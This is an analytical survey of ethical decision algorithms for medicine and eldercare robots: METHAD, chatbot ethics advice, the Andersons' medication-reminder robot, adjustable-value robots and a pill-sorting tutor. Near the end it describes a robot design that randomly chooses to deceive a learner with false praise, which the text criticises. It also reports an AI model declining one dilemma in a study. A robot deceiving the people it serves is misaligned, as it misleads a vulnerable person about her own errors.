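Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that METHAD is biased towards intervention. They point out that it treats every score as either for or against treatment, with no neutral category. This alone creates little bias, because the dividing line is in the middle of the scale and the user can see that a score of 0.52 is close to it. It would still be sensible to give no recommendation for scores near 0.5. They also object that METHAD counts outcomes twice, once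 under beneficence and once under non-maleficence. Counting harms separately should make the program more cautious about treatment, so this need not favour intervention either. But it does mean that two of the three principles concern medical outcomes, with only autonomy to set against them, which fits the error about refusals.

Their point about the inputs is harder to answer because, as with MedEthEx, two users could rate the same patient differently and get different advice. The team's test did not measure this variation, since each case went into the database with one set of values.

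The omission of justice drew the harshest criticism. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) call any such algorithm unethical if it leaves justice out, because unequal access to care affects the decisions it advises on. METHAD's developers left justice out because a program with the wrong theory of justice could do more damage than one that openly has none. That concern is reasonable, but leaving out an input does not remove its influence from the labels. A committee that refuses a futile treatment may be thinking partly of other patients who need the bed. METHAD would then attribute that decision to the patient's own prospects, which might be one reason it did poorly on futile treatment.

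*The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022) criticises METHAD for its poorly defined problem statement, unrepresentative training data, and assumption that a programmer can encode the ethical framework.

Meier and colleagues replied in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into criticism of how they developed METHAD and the more general question of whether anyone should use such systems. In their original paper, they had already conceded that committee decisions are not morally objective and that METHAD would need hundreds more cases, and had ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject the paper's suggestion that machines might one day replace human ethical judgement in some settings, such as emergencies with too many decisions for people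 to make.

The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* examined 44 publications, many of them about METHAD, and found only one based on empirical research.

### Chatbots as ethics advisers

Eight months after the METHAD paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let clinicians describe a dilemma in their own words instead of entering twenty values. In his 2026 comparison, Meier examines how ChatGPT handled a case that other researchers had given it in 2023. A woman in labour at 36 weeks refuses a caesarean that her obstetrician considers necessary because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby. The chatbot went through the four principles one by one, and Meier thinks it dealt well with beneficence and justice.

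He finds serious mistakes in the rest. ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her for her own sake was ethically equivalent to overriding her for the baby's. Meier holds that only the danger to the baby could justify overriding her, so he concludes that ChatGPT failed to respect a competent person's right to refuse treatment for herself. Some people would dispute his standard and say that her refusal of surgery is binding in both situations, but they would also object to an answer that lets doctors override a refusal affecting only herself. METHAD and ChatGPT had trouble with the same kind of case, although they work very differently.

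These findings come from one case and one model from 2023, and Meier warns against applying them to other chatbots or later versions. His argument about explanations is more durable. ChatGPT can give reasons for its advice, but those reasons may not be what produced it. METHAD gives no reasons in words, but its weights produce its score. In Moor's terms, METHAD clearly represents autonomy and uses it to reach a recommendation, while a chatbot's paragraph about autonomy does not show that the chatbot did the same.

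Meier also observes that many chatbots avoid definite ethical advice because their makers restrict what they may say. More recent models give such advice if the question requires a yes or no. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, three times each. They got a valid answer in 897 of 900 attempts. In the other three, Claude refused to answer the same case.

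All five models gave the same answer in only 32 of the 59 cases that could be compared. In 13 others, only Llama, which answered no much more often than the rest, gave a different answer. The four larger models therefore agreed in 45 cases and disagreed in 14, or about one in four, so a clinician's choice of chatbot could change the advice she gets.

She also could not use a model's stated confidence to judge when to be careful. Gemini's stated confidence was the highest, with a median of 0.95, but its answer changed between runs in six of the 60 cases. Claude's was the lowest, with a median of 0.75, and its answers never changed. Models that gave the same answer could also differ in their reasoning. The researchers compared the reasons for seven cases in which every model answered no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially.

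These results don't show which model gives the best advice, because Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers. The dilemmas had a median length of only 18 words, and the panel that wrote them included no trained ethicist. Mitsuyama and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which six ethicists assessed GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases and found limits in how it handled nuance and context, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

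Meier considers a numerical comparison between METHAD and ChatGPT difficult because their inputs and outputs differ so much. Researchers could still give written versions of METHAD's 69 cases to a current language model, ask for a score from 0 to 1 for each, and compare the scores with the same labels. The main problem is that the cases come from published books, which may be in the model's training data, so a fair test would need new cases.

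Meier's ideal adviser would give both a definite score and a justification in words. A language model could write a justification for METHAD's score, but unless it derived this from the weights and inputs that produced the score, the clinician would get a persuasive argument that didn't reflect how the score was calculated. For now, Meier recommends both kinds of system for teaching and would leave real decisions to people.

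## The Andersons' eldercare robot: reminding, warning and notifying

After MedEthEx, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson put the same kind of rule into a robot that acts without a clinician reviewing its decisions first. MedEthEx's user enters the facts herself and can ignore bad advice, but a robot that manages a resident's medication has to rely on its sensors and on information that staff entered beforehand. By the time anyone disagrees with its decision, it has already bothered the resident or called the nurse.

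Anderson and Anderson presented their first design for an eldercare system in *ETHEL* (2008). By 2010 they had a prototype running on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they write that they believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They then worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on a robot with more tasks. The three presented it in *A Value Driven Agent*, a 2017 workshop paper, and their *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes simulated and physical versions.

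### What the first robot could do

The Nao robot reminded people to take their medicine. For each medicine, a human overseer entered when to take it, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable) and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur. The overseer also entered the most good the medicine could do and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. The robot used this information to calculate how far each of its options satisfied or violated each duty, and it updated the scores as time passed. The Andersons wrote in Scientific American in 2010 that the robot could choose among only a few options, such as reminding the patient again, deciding when to do so, or accepting a refusal.

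In later papers, ETHEL is the name of an imaginary robot that does much more. She (the Andersons' pronoun) makes the rounds of an assisted living facility, fetches a book, and breaks off to find a nurse for a resident in distress. When a man in the middle of a conversation puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, she accepts the delay. Later he ignores a second reminder, and she tells a nurse because his doctor expects him to be in a lot of pain soon without the drug. The Andersons present this as a vision of the near future, not as a report of what the Nao did.

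The scenario illustrates the Andersons' aim, which they call case-supported principle-based behaviour. The machine ranks all its possible actions by a principle and performs the best one. A robot that used ethics only to veto bad actions would never have a moral reason to go and find the nurse. The principle is "case-supported" because it comes from cases on which ethicists agree, so someone who questions an action can trace it to a clause of the principle and then to the cases behind that clause.

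### How GenEth builds a principle

The Nao's rule came from MedEthEx, whose duties and scales the team had fixed in advance. The Andersons next wrote GenEth, a program that works out the duties, the scales and the decision principle in a dialogue with an ethicist. It starts without any duties, treats all actions as equally preferable, and asks for cases. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, describe a session about whether a robot should notify an overseer when a patient refuses medicine:

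1. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine. The ethicist wants the robot to notify, because not notifying involves harm. GenEth proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the ethicist confirms it. Notifying scores +1 on this duty and not notifying −1.
2. GenEth asks for a case with the opposite answer. The ethicist describes a medicine that would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Since the right action here is the one without the benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so the duty becomes to maximise it. But now the right action does worse on the only duty in play, and GenEth asks what else could favour it. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy, and then applies it to the first case too.
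3. The third medicine would remove debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wants the robot to notify. GenEth objects that the scores are the same as in the second case while the answer is different. The ethicist removes the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit, so that it runs from −2 to +2.

After each case GenEth updates the rule by the same learning technique as MedEthEx. The result is the medication principle. With Δ again meaning the first action's score minus the second's, notifying is preferable to not notifying if at least one of these clauses holds:

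1. Δharm prevention ≥ 1
2. Δbenefit ≥ 3
3. Δharm prevention ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, work through an example with two duties, harm prevention and autonomy. Keeping quiet about a patient's refusal allows one degree of harm and respects autonomy by one degree, so its profile is (−1, 1). The profile of notifying is (1, −1). Subtracting the first profile from the second gives (1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2), so notifying is two degrees better on harm prevention and two degrees worse on autonomy. The first clause requires a differential of at least 1 on harm prevention, so the robot should notify. With the actions swapped, the differentials are (−2, 2), which satisfy no clause.

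The third clause is misleading as written. When a patient refuses, notifying always scores −2 on autonomy relative to not notifying, so the clause can never support notifying. It matters when the program tests whether not notifying is preferable. In the case of the slightly more comfortable patient, not notifying has differentials of 0 for harm, −2 for benefit and 2 for autonomy, which satisfy the clause. Under this principle, the robot should report a refusal that will lead to harm or to the loss of a considerable benefit, and should otherwise leave the patient alone.

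This is the same pattern as MedEthEx's advice on doubtful refusals, with "notify" in place of "try again". GenEth's scale gives every refusal the same +1 for autonomy, so the half of MedEthEx's table that covers fully autonomous refusals is gone. Anderson and Anderson explain that the new dilemma does not need as wide a range for that duty. Under MedEthEx, a doctor should accept the decision of the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, whereas a robot following the medication principle would report him. Reporting him is defensible because a nurse can find out whether he means it and a robot probably can't, but it is harder to defend reporting him again on the tenth evening that he refuses for the same reason.

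The threshold for harm also determines how long to wait, which guidance for human carers leaves to their judgement. In an invented example, a missed dose will do one degree of harm after four hours, and the harm builds up evenly. Two hours after the refusal, notifying scores 0.5 on harm and not notifying scores −0.5, so the difference reaches 1 and the robot calls the nurse. If the overseer had entered eight hours instead of four, the robot would call after four hours. How long the robot waits therefore depends on a number the overseer entered, which is at least easy to inspect and correct.

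In a fourth case, the medicine offers only a small benefit, but this time the patient doesn't respond at all. The ethicist wanted the robot to notify. GenEth found another contradiction with the second case, which the ethicist resolved by introducing a duty to maximise interaction. Under the clause this added to the principle, the robot should notify if doing so scores at least 1 higher on that duty.

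GenEth is good at detecting when an ethicist gives different answers to cases she has described identically. But she can always remove the contradiction by adding a feature or extending a scale, as she did twice here. Both distinctions were sensible, though GenEth would also have accepted poor ones, because it checks only that the scores and answers are consistent.

### Six actions and seven duties

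The robot developed with Berenz chooses among six actions. It can charge its battery, remind the resident about a medicine and bring it to her, engage with her if she has not moved for some time, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it waits for tasks ("seek task"). Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how it decides:

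1. Sensor data and the staff's instructions set ten perceptions to true or false. They are low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning.
2. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, converts the perceptions into a table that scores each action on each of seven duties. A program derived the tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist.
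3. A principle with ten clauses compares the actions in pairs and ranks them.
4. The robot performs the top action, and the process starts again.

One of their published tables describes a situation close to that of the resident who refuses her evening tablets. The robot is fully charged, it is time for the medicine, the robot has reminded her and she has refused. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty and a negative one that it violates it:

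| | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The other two duties, to minimise non-interaction and to prevent persistent immobility, score 0 for every action here. The rows follow the robot's ranking, and the robot warns her because that action ranks first.

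Warning beats notifying under the fifth clause, which favours an action that scores no worse on any duty except readiness, where it may be up to one point worse. The two actions score the same except on autonomy, which warning damages less. Both beat seeking a task under the seventh clause, which requires an advantage of at least one point on harm but allows a loss of up to two points on doing good and any loss on autonomy. Seeking a task beats charging because it does more good.

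If the resident ignores the warning, the robot's perceptions change and so does the table, and the robot is meant to notify the overseer. Before any refusal, reminding ranks first in a table from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, because it is the only action that honours a commitment.

A warning is a fourth possible response to the refusal, besides accepting it, asking again and calling the nurse. It gives the resident a chance to explain herself or reconsider before anyone else hears about it, but it also puts pressure on her. The team that built MedEthEx counted a decision made under outside pressure as less autonomous, so if she swallows the tablet to stop the robot from reporting her, her consent is doubtful by their own standard. The score of −1 reflects some loss of autonomy, but someone had to decide that a warning is half as bad as a report.

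The robot's choice depends heavily on the scores for harm. If they were all 0, as they might be for a vitamin, the same ten clauses would rank seeking a task first, and the robot would leave her alone. However, the decision tree's only inputs are the ten perceptions, and none of them records which medicine she has refused or how dangerous it is to miss. On this description, it would therefore produce the same table for a vitamin and a heart drug. The Nao had the overseer's estimates of harm for each medicine. The later design needs at least one more perception, such as "missing this dose is dangerous", to make the same distinction.

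Ranking six actions raises a problem that choosing between two does not. Anderson and Anderson describe the preference relation as transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The ten published clauses do not guarantee this. Take three actions that differ only in readiness, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The fifth clause allows a one-point loss of readiness, so the second action ties with each of the others, but the first ranks above the third. A sorting routine that compares only neighbours could therefore leave the third action at the top. Here the result would be a flatter battery, and the ranking in the table above does not have this problem, but builders of a larger system would need to check for it.

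Explicit principles are supposed to let a robot justify what it does. Liao and colleagues concede that the robot as it stood could not explain its choices, because much of the relevant knowledge was only implicit. To fix this, they represent each action that satisfies at least one duty as an argument, and each preference as an attack on the less preferable action. In the table, reminding and engaging are excluded because they satisfy no duty. Warning attacks notifying, seeking a task and charging, and nothing attacks warning. If the resident asks why the robot didn't simply call the nurse, the robot could use this structure to answer that a warning was just as good in every other respect and overrode her wishes less.

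### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed counting a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The Andersons adapted the idea to ask whether a machine's answers to moral dilemmas match those of ethicists. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) gave 28 written dilemmas to five ethicists, identified only by number, one of whom was the project's own ethicist. The dilemmas came from four domains for which GenEth had produced principles: medication reminding, whether to try again with a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and when a car should take control from its driver.

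The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. The project's own ethicist agreed every time. Excluding that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between two actions.

About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and its principles fit those by construction. Agreement on them shows that other ethicists accept the training labels. Only the remaining eleven or so questions test whether the principles extend to new cases, and the 88 per cent figure covers both kinds of question.

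Anderson and Anderson emphasise that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on all 28 dilemmas, and take this as evidence of consensus. They report 17 dissenting answers, spread over 11 dilemmas. Since no dilemma could have more than two dissenters without losing the majority, six dilemmas must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. The project's own ethicist never dissented. So on six dilemmas the four outside ethicists split evenly, and there was a majority only because the project's ethicist also voted.

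The Andersons think agreement would rise if the questions pointed more clearly to the relevant ethical features. It probably would, but people disagree largely about the features themselves. Telling an ethicist that a refusal "involves harm" supplies the judgement that is hardest for the robot to make. The test also used written dilemmas and didn't involve residents, so a nursing home can't use it to judge whether the robot would apply its principle correctly or whether anyone would want to live with it.

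### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons think ethicists' opinions should settle what a robot does, partly because ethicists agree about many cases. They suggest that disputed questions get most of the attention, much as newspapers report disasters more than good news. They add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons hold that machines should not make the decision.

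The last step makes this position cautious, because it would keep robots out of the most controversial parts of medicine. The position also fits the Andersons' view, in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (2015), that a robot's designers are responsible for its actions. The test gives some support to the second step too. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, which is a question about how one person should treat another, and agreed more in the three domains better suited to machines.

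But how cautious the policy is depends on its definition of consensus. If consensus means that nobody dissents, the policy excludes 11 of the 28 dilemmas. If a majority of five is enough, it excludes none, not even the six on which the outside ethicists were evenly divided. A designer who wants to deploy a robot has an obvious reason to prefer the second definition.

Even if the ethicists agreed unanimously, the residents might not. One resident may have asked the staff to make sure she takes her tablets, and would be upset to learn that the robot had done nothing about a refusal. Her neighbour may regard any report to the nurse as spying. The principle treats them alike if they refuse the same medicine. An ethicist could add a feature for what each resident wants, and GenEth would accommodate it, but then the resident's own view would help decide what the ethicists' consensus was supposed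 to decide.

Cultural differences raise a similar problem. In a home where families normally share in medical decisions, an ethicist might count a call to the resident's daughter as respectful, while an ethicist elsewhere might count it as a serious breach of privacy. They would disagree about whether the score should be positive or negative, as well as about its size. Anderson and Anderson point out that GenEth can show exactly where such a disagreement lies, whether in the features, their degrees or their relative weight. This would help a committee drafting a principle, but the ethicists would still have to resolve the disagreement themselves.

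A robot already in use can't strictly follow a policy of acting only on questions that ethicists have settled, because sooner or later a resident will refuse medication in circumstances that none of them considered. The natural fallback is to pass the case to a person, but in the medication dilemma that means notifying the overseer, which is one of the two actions in dispute. Notifying whenever the robot is unsure overrides the resident's privacy in every doubtful case, while staying silent accepts the risk of harm. Perhaps notifying is the better default, since a nurse can apologise for an unnecessary visit, but someone still has to choose a default when ethicists haven't reached a consensus.

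### When the robot has the facts wrong

The principle also depends on correct perceptions. Liao and colleagues note that perceptions are often unreliable, but the robot treats them all as facts. If its sensors reported both a low battery and a full one, it would accept both. Liao and colleagues propose adding rules for reasoning about such conflicts. For example, a low battery implies that the battery is not full, and a full battery implies that it is not low, if the battery is working normally. If the robot also learns that the battery is abnormal, it keeps "low battery" and discards "fully charged".

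That method catches perceptions that contradict each other, but many errors produce no contradiction. If a resident without her hearing aid says "No, what?" and the robot registers a refusal, every other perception still fits, and the robot follows the table above and warns her that it will call someone. She would be annoyed, but a nurse could correct the mistake. Missing a real refusal is more dangerous. None of the ten perceptions records that she has swallowed the tablet, so if she accepts it politely and puts it in her pocket, the robot registers no refusal and has nothing to respond to.

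Degrees of confidence would help, because a robot only 60 per cent sure that a resident had refused could ask her to repeat herself. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged in 2014 that probability matters, and left handling it to whichever part of a system supplies the scores. The later robot's perceptions are either true or false, so the robot applies its principle to a doubtful refusal just as it would to a certain one.

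Even with perfect hearing, the robot could not determine why a resident refused her medication. It registers "refused medication" and warns both the resident who has decided that the tablet isn't worth the dizziness and the one who thinks she has already taken it. The second resident only needs someone to show her the full compartment in her pill box. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, and includes medication reminders among the tasks for which they might use a robot.

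## A medication robot whose values can be adjusted

The Andersons' robot applies one principle to every resident, regardless of their preferences. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, argue that the right behaviour also depends on where the robot works. In one of their examples, a remote caller steers a telepresence robot around the building to see and talk to people, and wants to follow a resident into the common room, where other residents may not want to be on camera. A home that uses the robot for remote care might let a doctor drive it in, while one that uses it for family calls might stop it at the door.

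Because building a different robot for each home would be difficult, Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin proposed a robot with an adjustable "character" in 2024. The robot so far exists only in simulation. Its character consists of three variables: the weight it gives to autonomy, the weight it gives to wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. Virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it, inspired the design.

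### When the robot may break a rule

Good carers sometimes break a rule for someone else's benefit, as when a nurse lets a husband stay past visiting hours because his wife is frightened. Ramanayake and Nallur call this pro-social rule bending and want robots to be capable of a limited form of it. Fixed rules cover ordinary situations, and a library of cases judged by a care practitioner lets the robot challenge the rules in unusual ones. It decides as follows:

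1. It checks its possible actions against the fixed rules.
2. It computes each action's utility, meaning how well the action would serve the resident's autonomy and wellbeing.
3. It retrieves similar cases from the library, with the practitioner's judgements.
4. It breaks a rule only if both its character settings and the retrieved cases support doing so. Otherwise it follows the rule.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A home's rule is to report every refusal of a prescribed medicine, and a resident refuses a mild painkiller. The robot can report her, or it can break the rule by accepting her refusal and making a note. On a scale from −1 to 1, the options score:

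| | Autonomy | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Report the refusal | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Accept the refusal | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Accepting scores 1.2 higher on autonomy and 0.6 lower on wellbeing. If the home sets the weights to 0.7 for autonomy and 0.3 for wellbeing, the balance is 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66, so the robot accepts. If the weights are swapped, the balance is 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.06, so the robot reports her.

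Suppose the risk setting is the lowest wellbeing score the robot will tolerate when it breaks a rule. At −0.3, the robot that favours autonomy may accept the refusal. At −0.1, it has to report her, however much weight it gives to autonomy. If the setting allows the robot to accept, it then consults the library, and it breaks the rule if the practitioner approved of accepting a refusal in a similar case.

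The library matters more if the medicine is a heart drug. Suppose reporting now scores 0.9 on wellbeing and accepting scores −0.9, while the autonomy scores stay the same. For the robot that favours autonomy, accepting still leads by 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.30, so its weights support letting her skip the drug. The risk limit would stop the robot from staying silent, but if somebody had switched the limit off, only the practitioner's judgement would.

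Under this safeguard, the cases can stop the robot from breaking a rule but can't make it break one. If the robot that favours wellbeing retrieves a case in which the practitioner thought it silly to report a refused painkiller, it still reports the resident. Whenever the settings and the cases disagree, the robot follows the rule, so whoever writes the rules has a lot of power over what it does. If the home's rule had been to keep refusals private, the robot would have responded to the same disagreement by not reporting the resident.

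### What the simulation can show

Ramanayake and Nallur ran the robot in a simulated home with an elderly resident and showed that changing the settings changed its behaviour. This mostly checks that the program works, since a robot that multiplies by weights should act differently when the weights change. A manager would need to know whether she can predict the behaviour from the settings, and in the painkiller example she would struggle. Lowering the weight on autonomy from 0.7 to 0.4, and raising the other weight to match, doesn't change what the robot does, but lowering it further to 0.3 reverses the decision.

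The researchers also consulted ethicists to find shortcomings in the robot's responses. This review is harder to interpret than the Andersons' comparison of answers, because an ethicist who dislikes a response may be objecting to how the robot decides or only to its settings at the time.

Calling three numbers a "character" is also an overstatement. In virtue ethics, a brave person can tell which risks are worth taking, whereas this robot has only a general tolerance for risk. The closest thing in the design to this judgement is the library, which belongs to the practitioner.

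It is hard to choose how much risk the robot should accept. In another of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, a resident tells a monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom. They suggest that the robot could wait outside for the usual length of her visit plus, for example, one standard deviation, and then go in or alert a care worker. If her baths last 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, the robot acts after 25 minutes. But if the times follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of ordinary baths last longer than that, and a woman who bathes daily would be disturbed needlessly about once a week. Waiting for two standard deviations would reduce this to about once every six weeks, but would leave her on the floor for an extra five minutes if she fell.

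Ramanayake and Nallur would adjust the wait based on her physical health, memory and any history of falls. They also point out that calling a care worker unnecessarily can take help away from another patient who needs it more.

### Whose settings they are

The main argument for adjustable values is that care workers want different things from robots. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a comparison of caregivers' views, found that participants' priorities varied with their social and cultural setting. Participants also often cited the same ethical consideration both for and against care robots. One carer might say that a robot protects a resident's autonomy because she no longer has to ask for help, and another that it threatens her autonomy because it watches her. Giving autonomy a weight can't settle that disagreement, because the two carers would score the same action differently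 on autonomy.

One objection is that the person who chooses the settings may not be the person who lives with the robot. Ramanayake and Nallur expect care homes to look for robots that fit their own principles, and they leave open whose autonomy should come first in a conflict. Jenkins and Draper (2015), who studied social robots for older people living at home, describe serious tensions between older people and their carers, which a robot can make worse. If a daughter wants to know about every missed tablet and her mother wants to be left alone, whoever controls the settings decides whose wishes the robot follows.

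Care homes use robots partly to reduce the staff's workload, and a robot that gives more weight to autonomy calls the nurse less often. A short-staffed home could therefore reduce its nurses' work by raising that weight, and the resulting neglect would look like respect for the residents' autonomy.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that all the groups consulted put residents' autonomy ahead of care. One relative said that a robot should motivate a resident to go to therapy but leave the decision to her. Residents also wanted a say in which of the robot's services they would use. But one participant put safety first when discussing residents who go back to their rooms alone, because staff might not be able to find them afterwards. Weighting the values allows for such an exception, since a large enough danger can outweigh a modest loss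 of autonomy, whereas a robot that always ranked autonomy first would ignore it.

The best reply to the objection is that every care robot acts on somebody's values. If the settings are fixed, the manufacturer has chosen them, and probably nobody in the home can inspect or change them. If they are adjustable, staff could write them into a resident's care plan, where she and her family can question them. Each resident could also choose her own weights, while the home kept control of the fixed rules and the case library. A military triage programme has tried something similar by matching software to one person's values. Jason Borenstein, an ethicist who worked on a rival design at Georgia Tech, partly supports this arrangement. AI-CARING's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Issues for Developing Future AI Assistants* reports his view that the primary user's wellbeing and goals should come first.

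Few residents could say whether they want a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. It would make more sense to ask each of them whether the robot should tell the nurse if they refuse a painkiller, a heart drug and so on, and to work out the weights from the answers.

The reply is weaker for residents with dementia. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the robot should perhaps always put wellbeing first if a patient cannot make decisions. METHAD at least gave some weight to such a patient's earlier wishes. A resident could choose her settings while she still has capacity, as with an advance directive, but somebody would have to decide when she may no longer change them.

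### Choosing between ethical theories

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, of Georgia Tech and Penn State, started from a different problem: philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), they planned a robot that would draw on utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's duties. If these recommended different actions, moral emotions such as empathy and guilt would determine which theory the robot followed.

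They proposed to calculate the robot's empathy in a situation as *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* is the situation's power to arouse the emotion, *θ* is the robot's threshold for it, and *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how necessary an empathic response is. For example, with the invented values *β* = 6, *θ* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, the robot's empathy is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. Somebody would still have to decide which moral theory a robot with that much empathy should follow.

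The version that Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, described in 2022 leaves the emotions out and never combines the theories' verdicts. It uses one ethical framework at a time, chosen in advance. The robot, a Nao like the Andersons', helps an older adult practise sorting pills into a container. When the learner makes a mistake, it must either give an accurate assessment or offer false encouragement so that she doesn't give up. It works in three steps:

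1. It classifies her performance as acceptable or poor, and her mood as calm or frustrated.
2. It finds the most similar case within the chosen framework. Each case contains a probability for each action, which the researchers derived from surveys.
3. It picks an action at random according to those probabilities, then picks a gesture to go with it.

In the team's worked example, the robot uses the utilitarian cases to respond to a learner who is calm and doing acceptably but has just made a mistake. The robot happens to select deception and makes a happy gesture.

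Two yes-or-no variables allow only four situations, so for now finding the most similar case means looking it up in a small table. Neither variable records what the mistake was, so the robot can't distinguish a vitamin in the wrong compartment from a double dose of a blood thinner, and might praise the learner for either.

The random choice is also hard to defend. If the probability of deception in a case is 30 per cent, the robot has only about a 3 per cent chance of staying truthful through ten such mistakes (0.7 to the tenth power). It is almost certain to deceive her sooner or later, even though honesty is the better-supported choice in that case. Chen and colleagues vary the gestures to keep the robot from becoming repetitive, but the robot could vary its gestures and still always choose the better-supported action. The problem is worst for the Kantian cases, because Kantians regard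 the duty not to lie as absolute. If the probabilities simply follow the share of answers, and one of 22 experts thought Kant would allow the false praise, a "Kantian" robot would lie about once in 22 times.

The choice of ethical framework is also a character setting, but a less practical one than the Dublin robot's. A care-home manager probably has a view on whether the robot should report a refused painkiller, but few have a view on whether it should follow Kantian ethics or the ethics of care. The researchers hope to make the choice less arbitrary. According to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, a robot "may one day" select its framework based on the features of the interaction.

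People have contributed to this design mainly by answering surveys. In early 2020 the team collected 100 responses from ordinary adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. It also invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 valid responses. The ordinary adults gave their own opinions, which the team calls folk morality, and the experts worked out what each of five ethical theories would recommend. The ordinary adults, and the experts when applying most of the theories, were wary of deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills badly. This is reassuring because false praise is most dangerous in that situation.

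The survey questions, however, were about one person teaching another. In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) describe a second survey of ordinary adults, which added a board game with an adult and swimming lessons for a young child to separate the effects of age and risk. They concede that whether the findings carry over to robots is "largely an open question". People might forgive a white lie from a kind teacher but resent it from a machine. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues later considered whether a robot should deceive. But opinions about robots can't show whether false praise helps anyone learn to sort pills. Testing that requires sessions with a robot, which the team was still planning in 2022.

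### Care robots outside the laboratory

Adjustable values are useful only if manufacturers build them in. Ramanayake and Nallur found many care robots on sale in 2022, including Paro, a companion robot that patients can pet, and Obi, which helps people eat. They found no evidence that any commercial model could reason about ethics, although some research prototypes addressed parts of the problem. They suspected that manufacturers lacked agreed standards to aim for, and offered seven scenarios as a start, including the bathroom door and the Andersons' medication dilemma. They warned that handling all seven would not make a robot ethical, but a care home could use the scenarios to see how a robot resolves conflicts before using it with residents.

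Their paper dates from June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether any care robot on sale in 2026 chooses its actions by an explicit ethical principle. Robots that run on language models make that question harder to answer. In *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues considered using ChatGPT alongside the surveys as a source of ethical judgements for their robot, and noted that ChatGPT may be less transparent than a library of cases.

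Trials of care robots often don't test how the robots handle ethical decisions. Bioethics Today describes a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family carers met Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained for conversation and emotional support. The researchers wanted to learn how such robots might help people with mild cognitive impairment. A robot could do well in a study like that without having any rule for what to do when someone refuses medication.

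A care home can partly test whether the robot weighs the harm of a missed dose by staging the medication scenario twice, once with a painkiller and once with a heart drug. If the robot responds identically, it is probably ignoring that harm. A different response could come from weighing the harm or only from a stored list, so the home would still have to ask the manufacturer which it is.

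## SLEEC rules: care robots governed by written norms

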